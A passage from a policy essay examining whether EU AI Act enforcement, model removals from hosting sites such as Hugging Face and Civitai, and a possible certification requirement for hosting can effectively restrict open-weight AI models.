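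These burdens seem acceptable for complete systems. Developers who clean their data have a reasonably safe way to publish, and those most at risk rely on a filter that users can delete, which doesn't really protect victims. The uncertainty about bare weights is harder to defend, because it leaves careful developers worried about a very large fine and may let careless ones avoid the ban by omitting an interface.

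### First steps in enforcement

The Commission's guidelines on how the prohibitions apply may reduce some of this uncertainty. It published a draft on the day the ban took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifier apps. App stores and search engines are among the main routes to finished apps, but people who run open models themselves can get the weights from hosting sites, and the Commission did not name any of those sites as recipients.

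The European Commission notes that individuals and organisations can complain to the national authorities or the AI Office, or go directly to court. In Germany, the supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI tasks. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times.

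## What developers, hosts and users do when a model is restricted

Removing a model from a hosting site matters only if it changes what people can use, which is the argument's fourth premise. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any order under the AI Act to take an open model off the market, so nobody can test the premise directly. The indirect evidence covers what developers have done on their own because of the Act, and what happened when websites removed models for other reasons. Most of the evidence on website removals concerns image generators that depict real people.

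### What uploaders write about the Act

If developers thought the Act threatened their models, signs of that concern should appear on Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched for the Act's names and number in about 4.2 million repository cards, one million discussions and 73 million commits (recorded changes to a repository's files). The search covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Two researchers read each match and sorted it into one of six categories. They agreed on 96% of the records and settled the rest together. Most false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for a language called Arosi.

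After this sorting, 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits remained, so about one card in 3,000 mentions the Act. Four fifths of those cards contain a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some uploaders declare that their model complies, though few explain how, and others tell users in the EU that they are responsible for complying.

Only nine cards claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One uploader wrote that "UNCERTIFIED is the default" because no authority exists that could confirm conformity with the Act. The conclusion is right for a model on its own, but the reason is wrong, because most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products' conformity. Another uploader mistook the Commission's rough test for a threshold in the Act, arguing that a model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10^23 operations.

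Users alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person started ten of these, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them. Of the other five, four were about licences or copyright, one was about a model's ethics, and none concerned a missing certificate.

The study measures how often people mention the Act, not whether they comply with it. It would miss a developer who published a training summary without naming the Act, but would count one who wrote "compliant" without any evidence. The study excluded text in other languages and could not cover private repositories or gated ones, where visitors must accept conditions or get approval before downloading. Some developers may have gated their models because of the Act. It also cannot count models that developers decided not to upload.

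Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some uploaders stay silent because they rely on the open-source exemption, perhaps mistakenly. The exemption requires a licence, and in earlier research they cite, only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared one in a form that software can read. Many models on the site are too small or specialised to need the exemption, so the silence does not prove widespread violations. It does suggest that most uploaders have not changed their public behaviour because of the Act.

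### Stability AI's old image models

Stability AI announced on Hugging Face that it had deprecated the open-weight models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. It said it wanted to consolidate its range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act in 2026.

Both models were old. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reported the release of version 2.0 in November 2022, and version 2.1 followed in December. According to VIPS, an educational site, two later Stability AI models produce much better images. The company therefore had little to gain from keeping the old ones. The Act also gave it more time than the announcement suggests, since the deadline for general-purpose models this old is August 2027. The duty to mark generated images began in 2026, but it applies to systems, not to weights alone.

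The Act probably brought forward a decision that Stability AI would have made anyway. The case still shows how the Act can reduce the supply of open models without any order or certification requirement, because even modest paperwork may be enough reason to withdraw a model that earns nothing.

People kept using the models after the withdrawal. In 2026 VIPS described version 2.1 as "still served by community pipelines". *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, an AI-generated help page and therefore a weak source, reports that Stability AI's code repository also disappeared from GitHub. According to the page, new installations that depended on the repository failed, existing ones kept working, and the developers of a popular interface switched to a copy that someone else maintained.

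### Licences that exclude the EU

Other companies have used licences to keep newer models out of the EU. The terms for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, give people living in the EU and companies based there no rights in its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Meta kept this exclusion for Llama 4. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Each release has its own licence, so later models from either company may have different terms.

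Terms that exclude the EU can spare a company a provider's duties under the Act, but the Act may not be the main reason companies use them. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general, and data protection law was probably at least as important to it as the Act.

If a repository is open to everyone, someone in Paris can download a model even if its licence does not permit them to use it. Meta goes further by gating its repositories, so users have to accept its terms, provide personal details and wait for approval. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined the discussions about an earlier gated model, Llama 3 8B. One thread about rejected requests had 53 replies. In several comments, users recommended copies of the weights that other people had uploaded, so someone whom Meta had refused could get the same model from another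 repository.

The exclusion is more effective against businesses. A company that uses a model without a licence risks a copyright claim. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also takes on the duties of the model's provider if it sells in the EU a system built on the model. It could not use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use the model. Most firms, including the one in the CV-ranking example, would probably choose another model.

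Meta's exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the multimodal models, so a company outside the EU could build such a product and sell it to customers in France. The Commission's rule covers models whose developers have clearly excluded the EU from both distribution and use, and it is doubtful that Meta has done so. If it has not, Meta remains the provider.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

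The best evidence on removal comes from Civitai. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were LoRA add-ons, and almost all produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person.

The researchers also examined 2,081 such models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, another family of image generators. About 96% depicted women, and none of the model cards the researchers read mentioned consent. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face hosted 197.

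In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and, in part, new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The EU had not yet banned systems that generate intimate images without consent, and no European authority had ordered Civitai to remove the models.

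Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised an effort to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The comparison is rough because Civitai's collection had changed by May and people may have saved other models privately or uploaded them elsewhere. But it suggests that most of the banned models did not reappear on the largest alternative site.

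Hugging Face already prohibited content that depicts people without their explicit consent, so the new uploads probably broke its rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models the news site had sent it links to. Transformer's later article, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reports that most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

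In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied how users of such models reacted. They analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a long-running thread on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Mentions of models, add-ons and other tools rose briefly in July and August. The researchers see this as a possible sign that Civitai's users had moved to the forum, but their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare this with earlier activity. Forum users also exchanged what they could no longer find on Civitai through file-sharing services and private groups.

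One person complained in July that the ban had forced users to make new add-ons privately, and that add-ons for two particular women were impossible to find. Replacements are easy to make because training an add-on takes only a few photographs, a good home computer and less than an hour, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

### Removed models that remain available

Two studies from 2026 measured how many removed models people could still download. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting each version and each copy separately. About three quarters were for sexual content or nudity, and more than a third were for imitating protected characters or brands. The collection therefore includes models that are lawful in many countries, such as those that draw nude fictional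 adults.

At least 41% of these models were copies that one site had taken from another. Sites import models automatically to enlarge their own collections, so much of the copying had nothing to do with avoiding a ban. One archive had 8,318 of the models, and Civitai had already removed 997 (12%) of those. The 12% applies only to models in that archive, although Wang and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of all the models in their study.

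The percentage is much higher in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which followed another part of 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. The study collected 4,216 working links to models, including 1,451 to models their publishers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all the explicit models came through a single archive site. Of those, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available through another link.

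The difference between 12% and 63% probably comes from how the researchers chose the models. Wang and colleagues examined everything in the archive that matched their search, including many models that no site had ever deleted. Cui and colleagues examined models that people were recommending to each other for making sexual images. These models are more likely to break a host's rules. Users also have more reason to share an archive link when the original no longer works.

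Neither figure measures how often removal succeeds. Cui and colleagues collected only working links, so a model that had vanished completely could not appear in their sample. Wang and colleagues likewise started with models that were still available somewhere. To measure success, researchers would need to start with a list of removed models and search for each one. The Civitai ban comes closest to such a test, but only because two separate counts can be compared.

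An authority that announces a removal in advance, or that must give the developer ten working days to respond, may give users time to copy the model. On 23 April 2025, a month before the ban on depicting real people, Civitai tightened its content rules. The next day, a large group of models from Civitai appeared in the archive that Wang and colleagues studied. The number of new models for restricted purposes on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

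Screening models before publication may work better. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there designed for photorealistic images of minors. But screening is incomplete across the wider group of sites, where Wang and colleagues later classified 1,105 models as advertised for sexual content involving minors, a category not limited to realistic images.

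### Language models

Image add-ons are easier to copy than most language models. They are usually smaller than a gigabyte, while the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the CV-ranking example take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Fewer people will save a file that large in case it disappears, and almost nobody could train a replacement at home. Removal could therefore be more effective against a large language model that few people have downloaded.

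Taking down copies has not been effective against famous models. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model continued to circulate, and in July Meta released the model's successor for anyone to download.

Similarly, an individual uploaded a leaked model from the French company Mistral AI to Hugging Face, the largest hosting site, without a licence. When Choksi and colleagues ranked the site's models by how steadily people took part in discussions about them, the leaked model was near the top.

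Choksi and colleagues also found that interest in most models fades quickly. Of the more than 1.1 million Hugging Face models they studied, only 8.5% had received any comments or proposed changes, and activity around a model lasted 43 days on average. Among models with longer activity, discussion typically fell to a low level after about 50 days. These figures don't measure downloads, and a company may use a model for years without discussing it. Still, the Commission would probably need longer than 50 days to request information, hear the developer and ask for a withdrawal. By then, many of the people who wanted the model would already have it, and others would have moved on to a newer one.

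### Who loses access

Casual users depend most on hosting sites. They look for a model where search engines and tutorials send them, and often give up if it is not there. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that distribution sites, rather than developers, are mainly responsible for how accessible models are. The 4chan data support this view. Medeiros and colleagues identified 17,702 requests for someone else to generate an image but could match only 62 with a response. Their software missed many responses, so more requests were probably answered, but people who could not make the images themselves evidently had trouble getting them.

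Some casual users learn the skills. Among the few 4chan users who posted under a name, 172 shared generated images, and 71 of these had started by only talking or asking. More than half of the 71 had previously been in contact with someone who shared tools or instructions. Other people use finished apps. On Reddit, the same researchers found advertisements for 54 commercial services that undress people in photographs. Deleting weights from a hosting site does not affect those services, but the AI Act's new prohibition does.

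A casual user who wants a language model for an ordinary purpose, such as summarising documents, is not much affected when one model is removed, though its developer loses a user. The user can choose from many other models.

Businesses may be easier to influence than casual users, because they need to show customers, insurers and sometimes authorities that they obtained a model lawfully. An archive copy is little use to them if the licence is unclear or nobody can confirm that the weights are unaltered. Similarly, according to a dataset card that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote, companies' purchasing policies would make unlicensed training data unusable until someone had audited it.

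A model's licence matters more to a business than where the file is hosted. If a developer released a model under Apache 2.0 and Hugging Face later deleted it, a company that already had the weights could normally keep using them. It could also download them from another site and compare their hashes with a trusted record to check that they hadn't been altered. But a firm that builds a high-risk system may need information from the model's developer for its conformity assessment. If the developer has left the EU and stopped answering questions, the firm might have to replace the model even if its copy still works.

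Inference services can end access to a model for all their customers at once. In a routine case, Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) announced that the company would retire Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 30 May 2026 and automatically send requests to the model's more expensive successor. Customers could not keep using the old version through Cloudflare, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could still run it.

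Inference services run their own copies of a model, so removing the weights from a hosting site does not automatically affect them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of their image models available through two such services, nearly all through one of them, and matched 1,517 of these to entries in the archive. An authority that wants to stop a service from offering a model therefore has to approach the service separately. That may be easier than dealing with an anonymous uploader, since an inference service has paying customers and a business to protect. Berlin's notice against the DeepSeek app similarly targeted a finished product and left the weights available.

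Determined users with local copies lose almost nothing, because nobody can disable their weights remotely. Ordinary software gradually becomes less useful once its developer stops fixing faults, but models change less after release. Choksi and colleagues describe them as mostly static, with outside contributors usually improving the documentation rather than the weights. A saved model should therefore work as well in three years as it does today, although better ones will have appeared.

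General models also make removed add-ons less important. In the material that Cui and colleagues collected, about 56% of the images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities, and hardly anyone publishes an add-on for a private person. Newer tools can animate a single photograph. About two thirds of the videos were made with Wan, an open-weight model whose developers report removing inappropriate material from its training data. Users had fine-tuned versions of it for sexual content. If a site deleted every add-on that depicts a named person, people who already have the general model and a modified version of it could still make such images and videos.

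### How much concentration helps

Most downloads go through a few hosting sites, where a few models account for most of them. Choksi and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for the majority of downloads. Hugging Face is the largest of these sites, so its decisions can affect far more people than any other site's.

Even the archive for removed models partly depends on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found that it mostly provides descriptions and links to files on other sites. For 2,099 of the 8,318 models they studied there, at least one download link led to Hugging Face. Those files were in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could break all these links by deleting those repositories, but the archive also lists other sources for many of the models.

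The repositories are harder to find than to delete because about 80% had no model card or an empty one, so a search for suspicious descriptions would miss them. Hugging Face could compare the files' fingerprints with those of models that Civitai had removed, but only if Civitai shared its records. Wang and colleagues recommend such cooperation because a ban on one site currently has little effect on copies elsewhere.

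Hugging Face may also become more sensitive to European law under a new owner. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy the company for $12.9 billion, according to a TechCrunch report that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI and has much more business in the EU to protect than an independent hosting site does, so it might remove a legally doubtful model sooner, even without a binding order.

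Strict rules on the largest site are effective because hosting is concentrated there, but they can also make it less concentrated. After Civitai tightened its rules, some of its users turned to an archive that publishes no content policy and, according to Wang and colleagues, no procedure for requesting a removal. If Hugging Face began to delete large numbers of models that people wanted for lawful work, other sites would have a strong reason to offer them. Officials would then have to deal with more hosts, some of them outside the EU and harder to contact.

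The effect of a removal therefore depends heavily on how widely the model has already been copied. In the earlier example, a company outside the EU uploads a language model and never answers the Commission's letters. If only a few hundred people had downloaded the model and nobody had copied it to another site, deleting it from Hugging Face could end almost all new access. If it had been one of the most popular models of the year, inference services would already be running it and other users would have uploaded compressed versions within days, so deleting the original repository would mainly inconvenience newcomers.

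## Whether certification should become a condition of hosting

The AI Act does not require models to be certified before they can be hosted, and the Commission could not add that requirement by itself. The EU would need a new law that created certificates for models and required hosting sites to refuse uncertified files. The argument's fifth premise is that such a law would be justified. The case for it is fairly strong for a small number of very capable open-weight models, but weak for most of the millions of files on hosting sites.

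### What the Commission can do without a new law

The Commission can adjust parts of the Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also make decisions about individual models. The table shows the extent of these powers.

| Step | Procedure | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Designate a model as systemic-risk | Commission decision | The provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but needs no certificate. |
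| Change the threshold of 10^25 operations | Delegated act | More or fewer providers have these duties. |
| Add a use to one of the eight areas in Annex III | Delegated act | More applications need a conformity assessment, but weights alone do not. |
| Require a notified body for more uses in Annex III | Delegated act | Outside assessors examine more applications, but not weights alone. |
| Propose an amendment after a review under Article 112 | Ordinary legislation | Certificates for models become possible if the Parliament and the Council agree. |

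If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, the language model in the CV-ranking example, at 6.3 × 10^24, would become a systemic-risk model. Its developer would lose the open-source exemption and would have to evaluate the model, but could still publish it without approval. The Commission would struggle to justify a threshold low enough to cover most open models, because Article 51, in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, lets it change the thresholds so that they reflect the state of the art.

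Article 112 requires the European Commission to review the Act regularly. The first report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May, covers prohibited practices and high-risk uses but not general-purpose models. Only new legislation can change the list of prohibitions, but the Commission can add a use to Annex III by itself if the use falls within an existing area and poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

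Most member states in the consultation saw no need to change the prohibitions, and many took the same view of Annex III, mainly because they had little experience with the rules. One state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover this risk, but it will keep monitoring it. The meetings took place in May and June 2025, so governments may have changed their minds since the security incidents of summer 2026.

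### The case for a duty on hosts

The main reason to check a model before release is that nobody can recall it afterwards or monitor how people use it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that investigators would also find it hard to trace an attack to a particular model.

Instead of requiring certification, officials could rely on developers' own statements, but these are hard to verify. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) expects regulators to accumulate self-assessments that nobody checks. According to the article, 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic training data. The 12% figure does not show how many developers break the law, because the Act requires only a summary of the training content and gives older models until August 2027.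 The Commission has also gained the power to demand documents and access since the article appeared in April. Certification would still help, because developers would have to support their claims before release instead of after officials question them.

Developers outside the EU can ignore the questions. Cerqueira Da Costa compares these developers with Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has little reason to cooperate.

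Hosting sites are few and easier to reach than developers. If the law required these sites to refuse uncertified models, officials could enforce the requirement even when a developer did not respond.

The case for making certification a condition of hosting assumes that the model is dangerous. If the model is a spam filter, it hardly matters that nobody can recall it or see who runs it. The case therefore supports a rule for models that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and legislators would need a way to identify them.

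### What the law would have to define

A certification rule for all models would cover many harmless ones, and even a rule limited to general-purpose models would include some that run on a laptop. The systemic-risk class is much smaller, but it is defined mainly by training compute. Meyers and colleagues think compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve, and they recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds.

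DeepSeek's R1 is De Gregorio's main example of a worrying open-weight model because it answered more than 90% of questions correctly in a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Yet a certification rule that began at 10^25 training operations would probably not have covered it, because its base model was trained with well under that amount. The Commission would have had to designate R1 individually for the rule to apply.

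The law would also need a test with a pass mark. R1 answered multiple-choice questions, and De Gregorio acknowledges the limits of such tests, which measure what a model has learned but not how much it would help an attacker in practice. The Commission's rules on model evaluations, published on EUR-Lex, let it specify the access it needs but set no score that a model must reach. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that European commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October that the EU wanted to advance work on model evaluation and verification with international partners.

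The lack of a general safety test is a serious objection, but legislators could start by requiring tests for a few dangerous capabilities. De Gregorio suggests controls on specific abilities, such as consistently producing working attacks on critical software flaws, instead of on whole models. Assessors would have to retest an open-weight model after fine-tuning away its safeguards, since users can remove them too.

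The choice of certifier involves a similar compromise. Notified bodies are scarce even for high-risk systems. The AI Office could examine models itself, but it already lacks staff, and it would later have to investigate models it had approved. If developers certified their own models, as most providers of high-risk systems will, the EU would need few new assessors. But self-certification would leave developers' claims unverified, which is one of the main problems the rule is meant to solve.

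#### Modified copies

A host would need a way to match each file to a certificate. Digital fingerprints would identify only exact copies. Software could also compare the weights and detect that one model probably derives from another. But a version without safeguards may have almost the same weights as the certified original, so a close match is better evidence of a file's origin than of its safety.

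If every modified version needed its own certificate, a popular model could require thousands of assessments. If modified versions inherited the original certificate, the hosting site would accept dangerous versions along with harmless ones. Inheritance makes more sense if the assessors have already tried to remove the model's safeguards and found that it still lacks dangerous abilities. Even then, someone could add such an ability by training the model further on specialised data, so the law would need a limit, much lower than the Commission's one-third test, beyond which a modified model counts as new.

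#### Existing files

A legislator could exempt the models already on Hugging Face, as the EU did for many existing high-risk systems, but then the most capable older models would stay online without a certificate. A deadline for certifying them would avoid this, but many uploaders have lost interest in their models and would probably not apply. Hugging Face would then have to delete files that nobody had found unsafe, including some that companies and researchers still use. Exempting all but the most capable existing models would cause much less disruption.

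### How many assessments a rule would require

If 1% of the 3.03 million model repositories on Hugging Face needed an assessment, that would be about 30,300 repositories. The 1% is only an illustration, and the number of distinct models would be lower.

If each assessment took one person ten working days, the total would be 303,000 days, or nearly 1,400 people working full time for a year. This is more than eight times the minimum staff that Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models.

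*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the present Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. At €400,000 each, 30,300 models would cost about €12 billion. Most would cost far less, because the estimate is a maximum and covers more than an assessment. At €10,000 each, the total would still be about €300 million, and people who earn nothing from their models would pay some of it.

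New uploads would add to the work. Hugging Face had more than 250,000 models in July 2023, so it has since gained roughly 73,000 repositories a month. If one per cent of those needed assessment, that would add about 730 assessments a month.

A rule limited to systemic-risk models would be much easier to run. If it covered 50 open-weight models and each assessment took 200 working days, twenty times as long as in the first example, the total would be 10,000 days, or about 45 people working for a year. At €400,000 per assessment, the cost would be €20 million, which is modest compared with what companies spend on training such models. The Act already requires providers to evaluate these models, so an assessor could start from their results.

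The figure of 50 is also only an illustration, and it assumes that modified versions do not need separate assessments. A narrow rule would still miss both efficient models such as R1 and the image add-ons that people use to depict real women. But the EU could realistically carry it out, while a rule covering 1% of all repositories would need a new branch of the certification industry.

### Objections and replies

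#### Researchers and volunteers

Wernick and Meding argue that many researchers lack the time, money and expertise to meet the Act's existing duties. The main research exemption covers putting a system into service solely for scientific research. It does not cover publishing the system, even though major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models. A certification rule would make this worse, because hosting sites would have to refuse uncertified models and other researchers could not use them to check the results. The 2023 coalition raised similar concerns about volunteer projects.

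A broad research exemption would address the objection, but companies might abuse it. Yew and colleagues mention the scientific research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. A high capability threshold would protect researchers better, because few university groups can afford to train the largest models and nobody would have to judge the motives of people who publish smaller ones.

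#### The ban on general monitoring

A host might have to examine every upload to find the models that needed a certificate, which would conflict with the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring. The EU could write an exception, or it could require hosts only to check a certificate number against an official register, so that they would not have to inspect any weights.

A register would work well for a large company publishing under its own name, but badly when an anonymous user uploads the same weights as an "experimental translation model" and claims that no certificate is necessary. The site would have to investigate such claims or accept that some false ones would succeed.

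#### Hosts outside the EU

If hosting required certification, some users would move to sites that ignore European law, as happened after Civitai tightened its rules. A supporter could answer that casual users and businesses rely on the well-known sites, so the requirement would still reduce the use of uncertified models.

This reply works for harms that casual users cause, such as intimate images made without consent. But the main argument for certifying very capable models concerns rarer and much worse harms, such as a biological attack, which one determined group could cause with a single copy. A check against these harms is most useful while the developer still has the only copies, so a rule for developers matters more than one for hosts. A duty on hosts would mainly make it harder to find models from developers who ignored the rule.

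#### Security research and competition

The most prominent recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. It concerns American policy, but most of its arguments would also apply to a European certification rule. The signatories accept that open release carries real risks. They argue, however, that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models that they could not see in closed ones. They also warn that early restrictions would weaken competition and drive innovation overseas.

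Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later that broad access might help attackers more than defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants models to be rigorously tested before release to settle such questions case by case.

The signatories' argument is stronger for cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it within days. Amodei's is stronger for biology, because hospitals have no equivalent of a software patch for a new virus. A certification test that treated the two risks alike would either block useful security tools or be too lenient about biological weapons.

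Even a well-designed test could harm competition, since large companies can more easily pay for an assessment and wait for the result. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities. It recommends regulating capability and risk instead of openness alone. Public funding for assessments, or fees based on the developer's income, would reduce the financial disadvantage for smaller developers, but not the delay.

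### Positions in 2025 and 2026

None of the main participants in the debate seems to have proposed making certification a condition of hosting. Anthropic comes closest by calling for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category, but in the blog post *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the independent developer Iaso (2026) replies that the company's proposals amount to a ban anyway. Mandatory testing bans only the models that fail, but if the test is very expensive or no open-weight model can pass it, the result is much the same as a ban.

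Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, EleutherAI and Mistral signed the open letter on the developers' side. The immediate cause of the campaign was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub would have to enforce a certification rule, so they have a direct interest in opposing it.

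Companies on both sides have money at stake. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud computing or other services to people who run open models. OpenAI warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but then signed the letter after its first publication (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

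Safety organisations in Europe have recently focused on enforcement and liability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the case for a new European approach. Shultz and colleagues do want hosts to carry out due diligence, but their concern is sexual deepfakes.

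Legislators disagree even about liability, which is less restrictive than certification because it makes companies pay for harm without requiring them to get permission to release a model. According to Soares, members of the Parliament asked for the liability directive to be revived, and the Commission then defended withdrawing it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that usually support the Commission's president. A majority for certifying open models therefore looks unlikely soon, though a serious incident could change that.

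The scholars in this debate mostly propose narrower measures. De Gregorio wants restrictions to be the exception, Meyers and colleagues want companies to share more information about risks, and Wernick and Meding want clearer protection for publishing research.

### Proposals short of a certificate

#### Evaluation before the weights are published

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to models that companies never release publicly. Legal experts disagree about this, but if the Act does cover such models, the AI Office could test a systemic-risk model while its developer still controlled every copy.

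The developer could still publish the weights before the AI Office finished its evaluation. An amendment could close this gap with a waiting period. For example, the developer of a systemic-risk model might have to announce an open release 30 days in advance and share its test results, and could then publish unless the Commission objected. This would block the most dangerous releases without requiring a certificate for every model. However, 30 days may be too short for a thorough evaluation, and a developer outside the EU could ignore the waiting period as easily as any other duty.

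#### Staged release

A developer could first offer a new model through an API or to selected users, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Before publishing them, the developer could still correct faults or withdraw the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its cybersecurity models so that they can find and fix flaws. Anthropic keeps the weights, so the project resembles only the first stage of such a release.

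De Gregorio also suggests publishing a model's core weights while keeping its most sensitive components behind access controls, but acknowledges that this is technically difficult. Staged release is easier, although a volunteer group may not be able to pay for the computers an API requires. Testers also cannot learn from a staged release what people will do once they can fine-tune the model, so they would need to test fine-tuning separately.

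#### Documentation checks by hosts

A hosting site could ask each uploader whether the model is general-purpose, who developed the original, and where to find the training summary. For a systemic-risk model, it could also ask for a public report on the safety evaluation. The site would check that the documents existed but would not have to judge whether they were accurate.

This would cost much less than certification and would help the AI Office find models whose developers had published nothing. The site could label incomplete entries and refuse only new systemic-risk models without a report, so a student could still upload a small experimental model. Dishonest uploaders could still lie. But about a third of the model repositories on Hugging Face have no model card, so a large part of the problem seems to be carelessness, which a compulsory form can reduce.

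Meyers and colleagues think platforms that host many models could be crucial for monitoring risks, although the Act barely considers them. They propose that everyone involved in supplying AI share the information others need to deal with incidents after release. For instance, a host could pass a report of a dangerous fault to the developer and to users who had asked for updates. Amazon and Microsoft, which run such platforms, supported or contributed to the paper, but the proposal would give them new duties.

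#### Labels and safe harbours

De Gregorio proposes that developers label models with any known ability to help with cyberattacks, and that governments protect developers from liability if they test their models properly and publish the results. A label would help a company choose a model for security work, but it would also show attackers which models to download.

Protection from liability is a more promising incentive because it rewards careful developers without stopping others from publishing. But it matters little to developers who face no serious risk of being sued, so the EU would probably have to strengthen its liability rules first. Those rules would need to account for how little control developers have over a model after release. Otherwise, as De Gregorio warns, broad liability would favour companies that keep their weights closed.
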